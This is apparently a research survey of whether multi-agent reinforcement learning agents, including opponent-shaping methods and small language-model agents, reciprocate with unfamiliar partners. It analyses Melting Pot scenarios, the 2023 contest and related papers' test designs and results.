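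In the two-player version, both players leave the map for five steps after an interaction and return with their inventories reset. Trained agents usually interact more than 50 times in a game, so they have many chances to retaliate and to resume cooperating.

### The ten partners in the two-player version

The table lists the ten partners that Agapiou and colleagues provide and the failure each can expose. The last two columns show what always-defect and tit-for-tat would earn in 50 interactions, assuming that every move is fully cooperative or fully uncooperative, that the partner in scenario 7 changes after 25 interactions, and that the one in scenario 8 needs only one punishment before it starts copying the agent's last move.

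| Scenario | Partner | Failure it can expose | Always-defect | Tit-for-tat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Always cooperates or always defects, chosen at random | Treating both kinds alike | 150 | 99.5 |
| 1 | Cooperates | Defecting without provocation | 250 | 150 |
| 2 | Defects | Continuing to cooperate while being exploited | 50 | 49 |
| 3 | Grim trigger | Defecting even once | 54 | 150 |
| 4 | Two-strikes grim trigger | Defecting more than once | 58 | 150 |
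| 5 | Tit-for-tat | Failing to end a cycle of retaliation | 54 | 150 |
| 6 | Tit-for-tat with occasional defections | Punishing every slip | – | – |
| 7 | Cooperates, then switches to defecting | Trusting an old partner for too long | 150 | 99 |
| 8 | Defects until punished, then plays tit-for-tat | Never punishing, or never making peace | 50 | 49 |
| 9 | As in 8, but with occasional defections | The same, or punishing every slip | – | – |

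Always-defect earns more than tit-for-tat in five of the eight scenarios with reported figures. Tit-for-tat still has the higher average, 112 to 102, because it earns about 100 points more in each of scenarios 3, 4 and 5. Agapiou and colleagues call unconditional defection the optimal strategy in scenarios 0, 1 and 2. But an agent that does well in scenario 1 by defecting from the start should do badly in scenario 3, and an average over all ten scenarios doesn't show this difference.

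Strict tit-for-tat does badly in scenario 8, where the partner defects until it is punished and then copies the agent. The agent cooperates first, suffers a defection and retaliates. The partner copies that defection, the agent copies it back, and both defect for the rest of the game. An agent that punished once and then cooperated twice in a row would restore cooperation and earn 142 points instead of 49. Scenario 2 begins in the same way, but the partner never starts cooperating, so the agent should cooperate at first and then defect.

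Scenario 6 is also harder for tit-for-tat than it looks. Suppose the partner defects by mistake in a tenth of the rounds in which it would otherwise cooperate. The first slip occurs after about 10 rounds, and the two players then take turns defecting. The partner is now due to cooperate every second round. If it slips in one of those rounds, both players defect, and they keep defecting until the game ends because neither ever cooperates by mistake. This mutual defection starts after another 20 rounds on average. A forgiving agent avoids it, but a strict one could score poorly here despite reciprocating as designed.

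Coins has a similar set of seven scenarios. In one the partner always cooperates, in another it always defects, and in a third it is one or the other at random. The remaining four partners reciprocate. The harshest respond to a single stolen coin, while the more generous ones wait for three within 150 steps. Two of the four begin their punishment with a period of spite, in which they go out of their way to take the agent's coins. The agent scores highest by cooperating with the four reciprocators and defecting in the other three scenarios, so a tester should report the two groups separately here too.

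### Conditional cleaners in Clean Up

Clean Up has seven players in Melting Pot. Five of its nine scenarios in version 2.0 use conditional cleaners, which are puppet bots that start and stop cleaning depending on how many others are cleaning.

| Scenario | Focal agents | Bots | When a bot cleans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 1 | When at least two others clean |
| 5 | 5 | 2 | When at least three others clean |
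| 6 | 6 | 1 | When at least three others clean |
| 7 | 2 | 5 | When at least three others clean |
| 8 | 6 | 1 | For the first 200 steps at least, then as in scenario 4 |

These scenarios can detect a group that leaves all the cleaning to the visitor. If no focal agent cleans, the bot stays away from the river too, except during its first 200 steps in scenario 8. The scenarios can also detect agents that stop cleaning too early. In the 2021 version, the more suspicious bot needed only two others to be cleaning. Two cleaners are usually enough to keep apples growing well, so a focal agent that saw three cleaners might go back to the orchard. The bot would then see only one other cleaner and leave too, so a single player would have to do all the work.

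The description of scenario 7 seems inconsistent. Agapiou and colleagues write that at least three focal agents can start the bots off by cleaning once, but the scenario has only two focal agents. If the bots wait for three others, two agents can't start them. Anyone using this scenario should first check in the code, or in a trial game with two constant cleaners, whether the bots ever begin.

In all five scenarios, the bots are the ones that reciprocate. Focal agents do well if some of them clean reliably, whether or not they respond to anyone's behaviour. Testing whether the focal agents reciprocate requires partners whose behaviour differs. Scenario 0 has four bots that clean constantly and don't object to free-riders, and scenario 1 has three that never clean. A tester can compare how much the focal agents clean in each, although the number of bots also differs. The free-riders and focal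 agents share the apples, so a focal agent that stops cleaning in protest also punishes its own group. In scenarios 2 and 3, the bots alternate between cleaning for 200 steps and eating for 200. They clean first in scenario 2 and eat first in scenario 3, where an agent that is quick to retaliate might treat them as free-riders before they start cleaning.

### Flaws in the 2021 prisoner's dilemma

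The only prisoner's dilemma in the 2021 version had eight players and a payoff of 4 for defecting on a cooperator. Two of its scenarios placed one focal agent among seven grim bots, which cooperated until they had suffered one or two defections. Leibo and colleagues describe two problems with these bots.

Once triggered, a bot defected on everybody, even players who had always cooperated with it. The bots it defected on were soon triggered too, and before long all seven were defecting. So if the focal agent defected on one bot, it could then face defection from others it had only cooperated with. Such a population punishes defection but gives an agent little reason to treat each partner according to how that partner has behaved.

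The other problem was that every game lasted exactly 1,000 steps. An agent that could tell when the game was about to end did best by cooperating until the bots no longer had time to retaliate, then defecting.

The rules for leaving the map also made retaliation difficult. After each interaction, the player with the smaller payoff disappeared for 200 steps, a fifth of the game, while the other kept playing. A cooperator who met a defector therefore scored less than the defector and could not retaliate soon. If the payoffs were equal, the player who had fired the beam stayed and the other left, so even two cooperators each had a reason to fire first.

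Agents that had learned to defect did very well against the grim bots. The table shows average returns for agents trained with A3C, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, either on their own reward or on reward shared by the group.

| Partners | Own reward | Shared reward | Scenario-trained | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training group | 7.1 | 20.0 | – | 0.9 |
| Unconditional cooperators | 30.9 | 5.7 | 55.7 | 1.9 |
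| One-strike grim bots | 32.9 | 9.1 | 36.8 | 5.4 |
| Two-strikes grim bots | 52.3 | 8.7 | 60.8 | 5.0 |

On the rescaled measure, the selfish agents score 0.85 against the two-strikes bots, and the agents trained on shared reward score 0.07. Yet among themselves, the selfish agents earned only 7.1 points, while the agents trained on shared reward earned 20.0 by cooperating. Defection probably scored well against the bots because each of the seven tolerates one defection and responds to the second, so a quick defector could defect successfully up to roughly 14 times, for 56 points. The bots also use up one another's tolerance, so the real limit is less clear, but the scenario-trained agent's 60.8 points are in the same range. A high score in these scenarios is therefore poor evidence of reciprocity.

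Version 2.0 removed the fixed ending. Most games, including the prisoner's dilemma, now last at least 1,000 steps and then have a 10 per cent chance of ending after each further 100, for an average of 2,000. As a result, an agent no longer gains by defecting late against tit-for-tat. Suppose it defects just before a possible ending and returns to cooperation if the game continues. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, it gains 2 points at once but has a 90 per cent chance of losing 3 in the next interaction, for an expected net loss of 0.7.

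The new version also makes both players leave the map for the same time after an interaction, 50 steps in the eight-player game, and resets both inventories. Its most useful addition for testing reciprocity is the two-player game, where a bot can't punish the wrong player. The eight-player grim bots may still do so. Agapiou and colleagues write that once a co-player defects on one of these bots, the bot defects for the rest of the game, and they mention no exception for innocent partners. This would matter most in the scenario where three focal agents visit five grim bots at once, because one agent's defection could bring punishment on the other two.

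### Good self-play scores and poor scores with strangers

Agents trained on shared reward show the generalization gap most clearly. In the 2021 results, they also lost much of their return with new partners in two other games, Bach or Stravinsky and Stag Hunt. In Bach or Stravinsky, two players have to make the same choice, but one prefers Bach and the other Stravinsky. In Stag Hunt, players earn 4 points each if both hunt stag, but a player who hunts stag alone gets nothing. Hunting hare always earns 2 points.

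| Game and partners | Own reward | Shared reward | Scenario-trained | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bach or Stravinsky, training group | 10.8 | 10.2 | – | 0.4 |
| Bach or Stravinsky, bots that choose Bach | 8.3 | 1.9 | 14.9 | 0.1 |
| Stag Hunt, training group | 29.8 | 26.0 | – | 1.2 |
| Stag Hunt, bots that hunt hare | 28.6 | 6.6 | 54.4 | 1.3 |

The two kinds of agent differ by only a few points in self-play, so their self-play scores can't be used to predict how they will do with unfamiliar partners. In Stag Hunt, the scores of agents trained on shared reward with a different algorithm, OPRE, fell even further, from 41.6 points with their training group to 2.4 with the hare hunters, barely above the random agent's score.

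Leibo and colleagues explain that agents trained on shared reward meet only cooperators in training, so defectors can exploit them in the test. This fits the result with hare hunters, who leave a stag hunter with nothing. It can't be the whole explanation, because in the prisoner's dilemma the same kind of agent earned only 5.7 points from partners who always cooperated. Cooperative bots may have collected most of the green resources first, a shortage that Agapiou and colleagues describe in the corresponding scenario of version 2.0. The agents may also have been slow to fire the beam. A low return in these games can result from losing races for resources as well as from misjudging partners. To tell which, the tester has to check what the agent collected after each kind of encounter.

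Other results favoured the agents trained on shared reward. In Clean Up, they were the only ones to do significantly better than random in either version. In visitor scenarios, Leibo and colleagues found that the bots themselves earned higher returns on average alongside agents trained on shared reward than alongside selfish ones. In version 2.0, which changed both the rules and the bots, agents trained on shared reward also did best in the prisoner's dilemma. So whether selfish or cooperative training did better in that game depended on details of the test that have little to do with reciprocity.

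### The 2023 contest

A public contest in 2023 gave outside teams an incentive to find whatever strategies scored well on the benchmark. Trivedi, Khan and colleagues (2024) report in *Melting Pot Contest* that it drew more than 600 participants. The contest used four games: the eight-player prisoner's dilemma, Clean Up, a farming game called Allelopathic Harvest, and Territory: Rooms, in which players claim walls and can invade one another's rooms. Teams could train agents however they liked and submit any program, including one written by hand.

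During development, teams had access to 22 public scenarios and the code of the bots in them. The organisers then built 51 held-out scenarios. For ten days, teams received scores on 12 of these and could adjust their agents in response. Each team then chose up to three of its existing entries for the final evaluation on all 51. Because the 12 scenarios had served as validation, only the other 39 were completely new. The final scores were averages over 80 games per scenario.

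Of the 23 teams in the final, 8 scored above the best of the earlier baseline agents. The winning team wrote separate rules by hand for each game. In the prisoner's dilemma, its agents preferred red resources and took green ones only if they could see no red. After collecting two of either colour, they approached the nearest available player and fired. This rule did not depend on what the partner had done, so the agents could not reciprocate. Trivedi and colleagues analysed eight entries and found that the overall winner was the weakest in the prisoner's dilemma, so its victory owed little to that game.

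Several leading teams thought agents should ideally treat partners according to their group. One wanted its agents to cooperate with each other and often defect on the bots, and said the k-strikes bots encouraged defection. Another had the same ideal but trained its agents simply to cooperate, because it couldn't find a reliable way to tell teammates from bots in the images. Cooperating with one's own side and defecting on strangers is close to the opposite of reciprocity, but it can raise the focal agents' average return. Another leading entry did contain a hand-written reciprocator, which sought cooperation until it had suffered five defections and then switched to defecting.

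In other games, teams did find ways to recognise their own agents. The winner's agents began Clean Up by lining up along the west wall. After 35 steps, the two nearest the water became cleaners and the rest harvested apples. In Territory: Rooms, the winner's agents identified themselves by firing their claiming beams in a fixed sequence. The developers designed these private habits, but self-play can produce similar ones by accident. One recording from Territory: Rooms shows two focal agents eliminating the only bot in the game and then peacefully dividing the territory, which counts as success under the focal per-capita return.

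Trivedi and colleagues found that teams with high focal returns often left the bots with low returns, and that hand-coded entries were especially prone to this. They had assumed that trained agents would not exploit the distinction between focal agents and bots, but had not considered that people might write rules to exploit it. They concluded that future contests should use several measures of welfare, more varied scenarios, and separate rankings for each game so that nobody can win by excelling at only a few games. The bots' returns are also an imperfect measure of reciprocity, because justified punishment lowers them too.

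The organisers labelled each scenario with the social skills it seemed to require. *Beyond the high score* (Tešić, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) used these labels to estimate which skills each entry had. Its model gives an entry one ability for each skill, such as reciprocity or forgiveness, and a base rate of success for when a skill isn't needed. It multiplies the relevant values to predict the entry's score in each scenario. Some lower-scoring entries had markedly higher reciprocity estimates than some higher-scoring ones. The leading entries had higher base rates, so they gained much of their advantage where the labelled social skills were not required.

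These estimates support the suspicion that contest rank was a poor guide to reciprocity, but they don't measure reciprocity directly, which would require examining the agents' moves. The model infers it from high scores in scenarios labelled as needing it. If a labelled scenario gives defectors high scores, as happened with the grim bots of 2021, an agent that always defects will receive a high estimate. The model also can't separate "teaching" from "sanctioning", because the two labels applied to exactly the same scenarios.

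### Results from 2025 and 2026

The Melting Pot scores from 2021 to 2023 measure the algorithms of those years and are weak evidence of what newer agents can do. Some later studies use the same games to answer different questions. *Generalizable Agent Modeling for Agent Collaboration-Competition Adaptation with Multi-Retrieval and Dynamic Generation* (2025) trained agents on five games and tested them on a sixth, from a set that included the prisoner's dilemma and Clean Up. A drop in returns in that test could come from the unfamiliar rules as well as the unfamiliar partners. *One Policy, Infinite NPCs* (2026) used the two-player prisoner's dilemma and Clean Up to check whether game characters act consistently with their assigned personalities. A character could be recognisably hostile or generous in every game without responding to its partner.

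In 2024, the organisers of the 2023 contest ran a successor for agents built on language models, described in *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025). The contest took place in Concordia, a simulator where players act and talk in ordinary language. It kept the division into substrates and background populations, as well as the resident and visitor modes. The five substrates included price negotiations, a labour strike that works only if enough workers join, and a reality show whose contestants discuss and then play games such as the prisoner's dilemma. All 25 teams had to use the same language model, Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters, and competed by writing the code that handled its memory, planning and instructions.

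Smith and colleagues rescaled scores using the lowest and highest values theoretically possible in each scenario. This avoids a problem with Melting Pot's scale, on which a poor reference agent can inflate the scores of other agents. The average score was 0.426, and only five entries did significantly better than a simple baseline called the "rational agent". Entries did particularly badly in scenarios that required persuasion or discouraging antisocial behaviour. The model was small even for its time and sometimes failed to produce a usable response, so these results don't show how the models of late 2026 would perform.

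Several participants said that their agents had done much better in the development scenarios than in the 14 held-out ones, which suggests that they had fitted their code to the partners and situations they knew. The scoring also has the reverse of Melting Pot's problem, because an agent that cooperated with everybody could do well in most scenarios. A focal agent is rewarded according to how many players cooperate, and most of the background populations tended to cooperate. The organisers included some uncooperative populations to check whether agents would adapt, and comparing an agent's behaviour in those scenarios with its behaviour in the rest is the useful test of reciprocity.

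## What trained reciprocators did against a few fixed opponents

In most papers that introduce a new way of learning to cooperate, the trained agent is frozen and then plays against always-cooperate, always-defect and a copy of itself. Some papers add agents trained by rival methods, but most use neither the Axelrod library nor Melting Pot's reciprocating bots. The usual test is easy to run and identifies agents that treat every partner alike. But always-cooperate and always-defect never change their behaviour during a game, so the test reveals little about how an agent responds to a partner that does.

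### What each opponent can reveal

Each opponent exposes one kind of failure, but on its own it can also give a good result to an agent that doesn't reciprocate.

| Opponent | Failure it can expose | Who passes without reciprocating |
|---|---|---|
| Always-cooperate | Defecting without provocation | Always-cooperate |
| Always-defect | Cooperating with a partner who never does | Always-defect |
| Own kind | Failing to cooperate with a similar agent | Always-cooperate, or agents with a shared private signal |
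| A best-responding opponent | Leaving room for profitable defection | An extortioner, who makes cooperation worthwhile but keeps most of the gain |

Testing against two opponents rules out more strategies than testing against one. *LOQA* (Aghajohari, Duque and colleagues, 2024) sets one minimum score against always-defect and another for agents playing each other. Always-defect reaches only the first, always-cooperate reaches only the second, and tit-for-tat reaches both. An agent that cooperates with its own kind and defects on everybody else, like the handshake strategies in the Axelrod library, also reaches both. A game against always-cooperate would distinguish that agent from tit-for-tat, because it would defect and tit-for-tat would cooperate.

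Even testing against all three usual opponents can miss large differences between agents. An agent that cooperates in round 1 and then repeats its partner's first move for the rest of the game makes exactly the same moves as tit-for-tat against always-cooperate, always-defect and a copy of itself. But a partner that cooperates once and then defects for 99 rounds earns 498 points against this agent, compared with 106 against tit-for-tat. Telling the two apart requires a partner that changes its behaviour partway through the game.

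### Best Response Shaping in Coins

The agents in this section mostly come from research on opponent shaping, in which an agent learns to influence how its partner learns. *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2017) introduced LOLA, an early method in which the agent takes account of its partner's next learning step. POLA looks a few steps further ahead. Aghajohari and colleagues' Best Response Shaping (BRS) instead trains the agent against a "detective", a neural network that learns to maximize its own reward against whichever agent it faces. The detective learns about the agent by simulating short games between the agent and a player that moves at random. The agent also trains against itself, which encourages it to cooperate with agents like itself.

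The test used Coins on a three-by-three grid, with 50 steps per game. Always-defect takes the shortest path to any coin, while always-cooperate goes only for coins of its own colour. Aghajohari and colleagues tested three BRS agents and six POLA agents, averaging the results of 32 games for each pairing.

The reported returns only make sense as average rewards per step. The edges of the grid wrap around, so a new coin is on average 1.5 steps away from the player who should collect it. If only one coin is on the grid at a time and each player takes only its own, each player collects one every three steps. That gives 0.33 points a step, very close to the reported 0.34 for two unconditional cooperators. The LOQA paper labels its scores as time averages and gives the same figure for POLA. Over a whole game against always-defect, BRS agents therefore lose about 5.5 points and POLA agents 1.5,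 while an agent that never retaliates loses 15.5.

The next table includes LOQA's agents because they played Coins on a grid of the same size for the same number of steps. The scores for always-defect follow from the rules, since two players who take every coin they can reach will score zero on average.

| Agent | Points per step with its own kind | Points per step against always-defect |
|---|---|---|
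| Always-cooperate | 0.34 | −0.31 |
| BRS | 0.33 | −0.11 |
| LOQA | 0.30 | −0.05 |
| POLA | 0.23 | −0.03 |
| Always-defect | 0 | 0 |

Among the three trained methods, the agents that do better with their own kind do worse against always-defect. Three methods are too few to establish a general trade-off, but the pattern suggests another explanation for POLA's good result against always-defect. Aghajohari and colleagues attribute that result to stronger retaliation, but an agent can also avoid losses to a defector by being less cooperative from the start.

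Games between BRS and POLA agents support the second explanation. Aghajohari and colleagues counted a turn as a defection if a player took the other's coin and as cooperation otherwise.

| Situation | Chance that POLA cooperates | Chance that BRS cooperates |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the game | 56% | 99.6% |
| After the partner cooperated | 87% | 99% |
| After the partner defected | 14% | 26% |
| After the agent cooperated and the partner defected | 69% | 16% |

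When a partner defected on a cooperating agent, BRS retaliated more reliably than POLA, defecting next in 798 of 950 cases compared with only 22 of 72 for POLA (fourth row). POLA appears more reliable in the third row because that row also includes turns in which the agent was already defecting. POLA's low figure there must come mainly from those turns.

POLA's apparent failure to retaliate should be interpreted with some caution because it rests on 72 cases from free play. In some of those cases, BRS may have defected to retaliate for an earlier theft, and POLA may have kept cooperating to make peace. Testing POLA against a scripted partner that defects once in an otherwise cooperative game would distinguish peacemaking from a failure to retaliate.

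The POLA averages also combine two kinds of agent. Two of the six exploited always-cooperate and other POLA agents but could not cooperate with themselves. The other four cooperated with themselves but were easier to exploit. The BRS agents reliably cooperated with always-cooperate and with themselves.

The fourth opponent was a tree search, which looks ahead for its best reply. It cooperated fully with the BRS agents but with none of the six POLA agents.

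An extortioner can also get a best-responding opponent to cooperate. When Aghajohari and colleagues left out self-play, their agents earned a high return against the tree search, which cooperated often but received little cooperation in return. These agents also exploited an opponent that always cooperated, and they failed to cooperate with one another. A tester who looked only at the agent's own return against the tree search might have preferred them. With the full method, the agent and the tree search each earned nearly as much as two unconditional cooperators would, which rules out extortion.

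### How unfamiliar the partners were

BRS agents never trained with always-cooperate or always-defect. The tree search was also new to them, although it plays the same role as the detective. But the developers plotted scores against both fixed opponents throughout training. If they used these curves to choose settings or a saved version, the two opponents were validation partners. This is hard to avoid because everyone in the field knows that these two opponents will be in the test.

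*Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (Lu, Willi and colleagues, 2022) introduced M-FOS, which learns to change its policy from game to game to steer a partner that is also learning. In the paper's iterated prisoner's dilemma tournament, the algorithms trained against each other, so M-FOS was scored against partners it had learned to play against. Mutual cooperation gave each player −1 a round, and mutual defection gave −2. M-FOS averaged −0.51 against a naive learner, which improves its own return as if its partner were fixed, and the naive learner averaged −2.14. Against LOLA, M-FOS averaged −0.73 and LOLA averaged −2.09.

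Mutual cooperation yields an average of −1, so M-FOS can only have scored higher by defecting on partners who cooperated. Its one cooperative result was −1.01 with another M-FOS agent, after the two had trained together. The tournament is good evidence that M-FOS can exploit familiar learners, but it doesn't show how M-FOS would play against an unfamiliar partner.

Khan, Willi and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games*, simplified M-FOS into SHAPER, a single network that keeps its memory from one game to the next. They trained it with naive learners, froze it, and tested it with naive learners that had new random starting parameters. The test shows that SHAPER had not simply memorised how to handle particular starting points, but it doesn't show what SHAPER would do with a partner that learns differently or not at all. In a version of Prisoner's Dilemma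 in the Matrix, SHAPER earned 22.4 points per game and the learner 21.5, while two naive learners trained together earned 5.6 each.

One of their experiments did change the partner's behaviour in a way SHAPER had not met in training. The partner, a naive learner in an iterated prisoner's dilemma, stopped learning after two games. SHAPER adapted by defecting against partners that had stopped as defectors and exploiting those that had stopped as cooperators. Khan and colleagues count this as a success because SHAPER's goal is to maximise its own return, but exploiting a cooperator is a clear failure to reciprocate.

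LOQA and Advantage Alignment were tested with more unfamiliar partners. LOQA assumes that the more a partner expects to gain from an action, the more often it will choose it, and trains the agent to make cooperation pay for the partner. The agents train against themselves and earlier versions of themselves. Aghajohari and colleagues then played ten trained LOQA agents against POLA, M-FOS, always-cooperate, always-defect and a random player, none of which had taken part in training. *Advantage Alignment Algorithms* (Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2024) followed the same procedure. Its method makes an agent more likely to choose actions that benefit its partner if the interaction has gone well for the agent so far, and less likely if it has gone badly. In Coins, these agents cooperated with always-cooperate and with each other, and always-defect could not exploit them.

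The LOQA paper also describes how retaliation can disappear without lowering the self-play score. In the iterated prisoner's dilemma, LOQA agents learned something close to tit-for-tat. If training continued for too long, they cooperated throughout almost every game and became less likely to retaliate against a defection. A game against always-defect would probably reveal this loss.

The claim that LOQA works on larger grids depends on scores with only two kinds of partner, other LOQA agents and agents that always defect. All three LOQA runs reached the strictest thresholds on grids up to six by six, and two did on a seven-by-seven grid. POLA and M-FOS failed on every grid larger than three by three. But the thresholds were lenient. On the smallest grid, the strictest one required only 0.1 points a step when the trained agents played each other, less than a third of what full cooperation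 earns.

### When the game makes the test too easy or too narrow

An agent can sometimes do well in Coins without memory. Khan and colleagues found that the Good Shepherd, a shaping method whose agent has no memory in this game, did about as well as SHAPER. In their version, a new coin appears as soon as a player picks one up. If both players and a coin are on the same square, one of the players has almost certainly just stolen a coin. An agent can therefore punish some thefts by looking only at the current position. It could appear to reciprocate yet not respond to anything that happened a few steps earlier.

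Shaping agents could also suppress an inexperienced partner's learning by collecting every coin before the partner reached it. Khan and colleagues recommend first checking that a new learner can make progress against an ordinary trained opponent.

Duque and colleagues give the penalty for a stolen coin as 3 points instead of the usual 2, so two players who take every coin would each lose an average of a quarter of a point per coin instead of averaging zero. Their games also lasted 16 steps instead of 50. Scores against always-defect from this version therefore can't be compared with those in the table above.

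Duque and colleagues also tested their agents in a negotiation game. Two players bid for items at the same time, and each item is worth 5 to one player and 1 to the other. Cooperating means bidding high only for the items one values more. Against always-defect, an unconditional cooperator averages 0.25 and another defector averages 0.30. Failing to retaliate therefore lowers a player's average by at most about 0.05, which makes it hard to distinguish a good reciprocator from a poor one. In their sample game, two Advantage Alignment agents began by defecting and gradually came to cooperate, so they were not nice in Axelrod's sense.

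The hardest test was Commons Harvest: Open, a Melting Pot game in which apples regrow only near other apples. Five copies of the trained agent shared the map with two bots that overharvest and had not appeared in training. Training had used the same arrangement, with two earlier versions of the agent in place of the bots. The best of ten training runs averaged 1.63 on Melting Pot's scale, and no other method averaged more than 0.94.

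The agents scored well with unfamiliar partners, but probably not because they reciprocated. The highest-scoring agents each guarded a bush and zapped anyone who approached. That protects the apples from greedy bots, but it would also drive away a visitor who had always harvested with restraint. Agents trained with more weight on the partner's interests left some apples on each bush and did better as a group, but they did not get the top score.

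### Cross-play between separately trained agents

Testers can also pair an agent with an unfamiliar partner trained by the same method in a different run. This test, called cross-play, exposes habits that only agents trained together share.

The leagues for LOQA and Advantage Alignment include some play between unfamiliar partners. In the Advantage Alignment league, ten agents of each type played ten of every other type. If the same applied within a type, 90 of the 100 same-type pairings were between agents from separate runs. Good same-type scores would then show more than ordinary self-play does, because agents from separate runs could not rely on habits from shared training.

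Averages can hide a few complete failures, though. LOQA agents earned an average of 0.30 points a step with each other, compared with 0.35 for unconditional cooperators. Every pair could have cooperated slightly less than fully, or six pairs in seven could have cooperated perfectly while the seventh earned nothing. The separate results for each POLA agent show that two of the six exploited the other four, which an average could have hidden. Testers should publish the score for every pair of runs.

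Agents from separate runs of one method still share an architecture, a reward and usually a training schedule, so they may develop similar habits independently. Pairing agents trained by different methods is a harder test. Khan and colleagues trained SHAPER, M-FOS and the Good Shepherd only with naive learners, then had them play Prisoner's Dilemma in the Matrix with each other. Each table cell gives the average return of the agent named on the left.

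| Agent | With SHAPER | With M-FOS | With the Good Shepherd |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAPER | 16.5 | 7.3 | 28.6 |
| M-FOS | 5.1 | 16.3 | 1.4 |
| Good Shepherd | 20.2 | 1.9 | 0 |

SHAPER and M-FOS each earned about 16 points when paired with their own type but far less with each other, and M-FOS lost more than two thirds of its return. Two Good Shepherd agents paired together earned nothing, most likely because they never interacted. That possibility makes the other returns hard to interpret too. M-FOS may have treated SHAPER as a defector or met it only a few times, and we can't tell which from returns alone. Melting Pot's own results have the same problem.

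### Whether more varied training partners help

In *Quantifying the effects of environment and population diversity in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, McKee, Leibo and colleagues (2021) tested whether training with more varied partners prepares an agent for unfamiliar ones. They trained agents in four games, in populations of one, two, four or eight. They then mixed agents from different populations on maps that both had trained on, so only the partners were unfamiliar. In the game HarvestPatch, a social dilemma about harvesting apples, one agent from one population joined five from another.

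McKee and colleagues measured diversity by estimating how likely two agents from the same population were to choose different actions in the same situation. Populations tended to be more diverse when they were larger or when their members had different preferences about how rewards should be shared. More diverse populations performed better in some games but not in others.

This is weak evidence about reciprocity, partly because the diversity measure covers every kind of action. Six greedy harvesters who take different routes to the apples count as diverse, although an agent that trained with them would never learn how a restrained partner behaves. Another reason is that the performance measure is the agent's own reward. In HarvestPatch, a visitor can raise its reward by harvesting greedily among five restrained players, without responding to anyone's behaviour.

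Keeping earlier versions of the agent as training partners adds variety with fewer resources. When Aghajohari and colleagues removed these versions from LOQA's training, the agents cooperated less with each other and lost more to always-defect. In BRS, removing the stored versions and the random noise added to them changed average performance only slightly but made results less consistent. Past versions of one agent may share the same blind spots. For teaching reciprocity, how partners respond to cooperation and defection probably matters more than how many partners there are. The 2026 work on in-context co-player inference used partners that differed in these responses.

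### Language models and other recent agents

In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) used reinforcement learning to train two copies of Gemma 2, a small model with 2 billion parameters, in games such as a 20-round prisoner's dilemma. Two naive learners ended in mutual defection, earning 1 point a round each. When one was a shaper, which learned across several games how its partner's behaviour changed, it earned 3.96 and its partner 0.10.

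After training, each pair played 100 more games together, so the shaper was tested with the partner it had trained to submit. Garcia Segura and colleagues also varied the partner's initial willingness to cooperate from about 25 to 75 per cent, but they trained a new shaper for each case. The results therefore show that the training method works from different starting points, but they don't show whether a finished shaper can handle a new partner. In another experiment, they changed the shaper's payoffs so that it gained most from mutual cooperation, and the pairs learned to cooperate. They could easily have added a single scripted defection to the test.

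Lin, Poupart and colleagues (2026), in *The Reciprocity Gradient*, studied a related problem in which players keep changing partners and rely on reputations. They placed one learning agent in a fixed population that followed an established rule for judging others. Several standard algorithms learned to treat everybody the same, although their partners' generosity depended on reputation. The paper's new method learned to treat partners differently and reached 99 per cent of the return from full cooperation. Its training and test populations were the same, so the result doesn't show how it would treat strangers. But the failures of the standard algorithms show that an agent can train entirely among reciprocators without learning to reciprocate.

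### Lost return and lost reciprocity

An agent that earns less with new partners may still be reciprocating perfectly. Over 100 rounds, tit-for-tat earns 201 points less against always-defect than against a copy of itself, and it has this generalization gap even though it responds exactly as intended. Conversely, an agent that exploits an unfamiliar cooperator earns more while abandoning reciprocity.

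Regret is therefore a fairer measure of lost return than the gap. BRS agents earn 0.44 points a step less against always-defect than with their own kind. A constant defector would earn about zero against the same opponent, so BRS agents could have earned only about 0.11 more by retaliating sooner. To measure lost reciprocity, the tester has to compare how the agent responds to cooperation and defection from familiar partners with how it responds to them from unfamiliar ones. The table lists each method's main claim and the partners used to test it, including those in later tests by other researchers.

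| Method and claim | Partners tested | Lost return | Lost reciprocity |
|---|---|---|---|
| BRS: a partner does best by cooperating fully | New: always-cooperate, always-defect, POLA, tree search. Familiar: own kind | Small, about 0.11 a step against always-defect | No sign of it; retaliated in 84% of cases against POLA |
| M-FOS: exploits other learners and cooperates with itself | Familiar: the learners it trained with. New, in a later test: SHAPER, Good Shepherd | Large with both new partners | Unknown; only returns are available |
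| SHAPER: steers learners towards better outcomes | Familiar kind: new naive learners. New: M-FOS, Good Shepherd, a learner that stops learning | Large with M-FOS, none with the Good Shepherd | Yes, with a partner who stopped learning as a cooperator |
| LOQA: learns to cooperate reciprocally at low cost | New: always-cooperate, always-defect, random player, POLA, M-FOS. Familiar: own kind | Small, about 0.05 a step against always-defect | Unknown with partners who change; retaliation weakened in long self-play |
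| Advantage Alignment: cooperates and resists exploitation | New: always-cooperate, always-defect, rival methods, Melting Pot bots. Familiar: own kind | None visible with the Melting Pot bots | Unknown; the best harvesters zapped every visitor |
| Language-model shaper: steers another model's learning | Familiar: the partner it trained with | Untested | Untested |

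## Working out which strategy a trained agent plays

Many tests report only returns, which can be identical for agents as different as tit-for-tat and grim trigger. To tell such agents apart, a tester has to infer each one's rule from its moves.

### Estimating cooperation after each outcome

A memory-one agent is the easiest case because, apart from the opening move, the tester has only four probabilities to estimate. The tester counts how often each outcome occurred and how often the agent cooperated in the round after each one. The table shows possible counts after 200 rounds with a partner that defects about one round in nine. As before, CD means that the agent cooperated and its partner defected.

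| Previous round | Times it occurred | Times the agent then cooperated | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC | 160 | 159 | 0.99 | 0.97–1.00 |
| CD | 20 | 3 | 0.15 | 0.05–0.36 |
| DC | 17 | 16 | 0.94 | 0.73–0.99 |
| DD | 2 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.09–0.91 |

The intervals are Wilson intervals, a standard kind of error bar that works for small counts. This agent almost never defects first, and it usually retaliates and then returns to cooperation. That resembles both tit-for-tat and a rule that cooperates after mutual defection (DD), because the game reached DD only twice. The difference matters when the agent plays another agent with the same strategy, because two tit-for-tat players who reach mutual defection stay there, while two players using the other rule return to cooperation in the next round.

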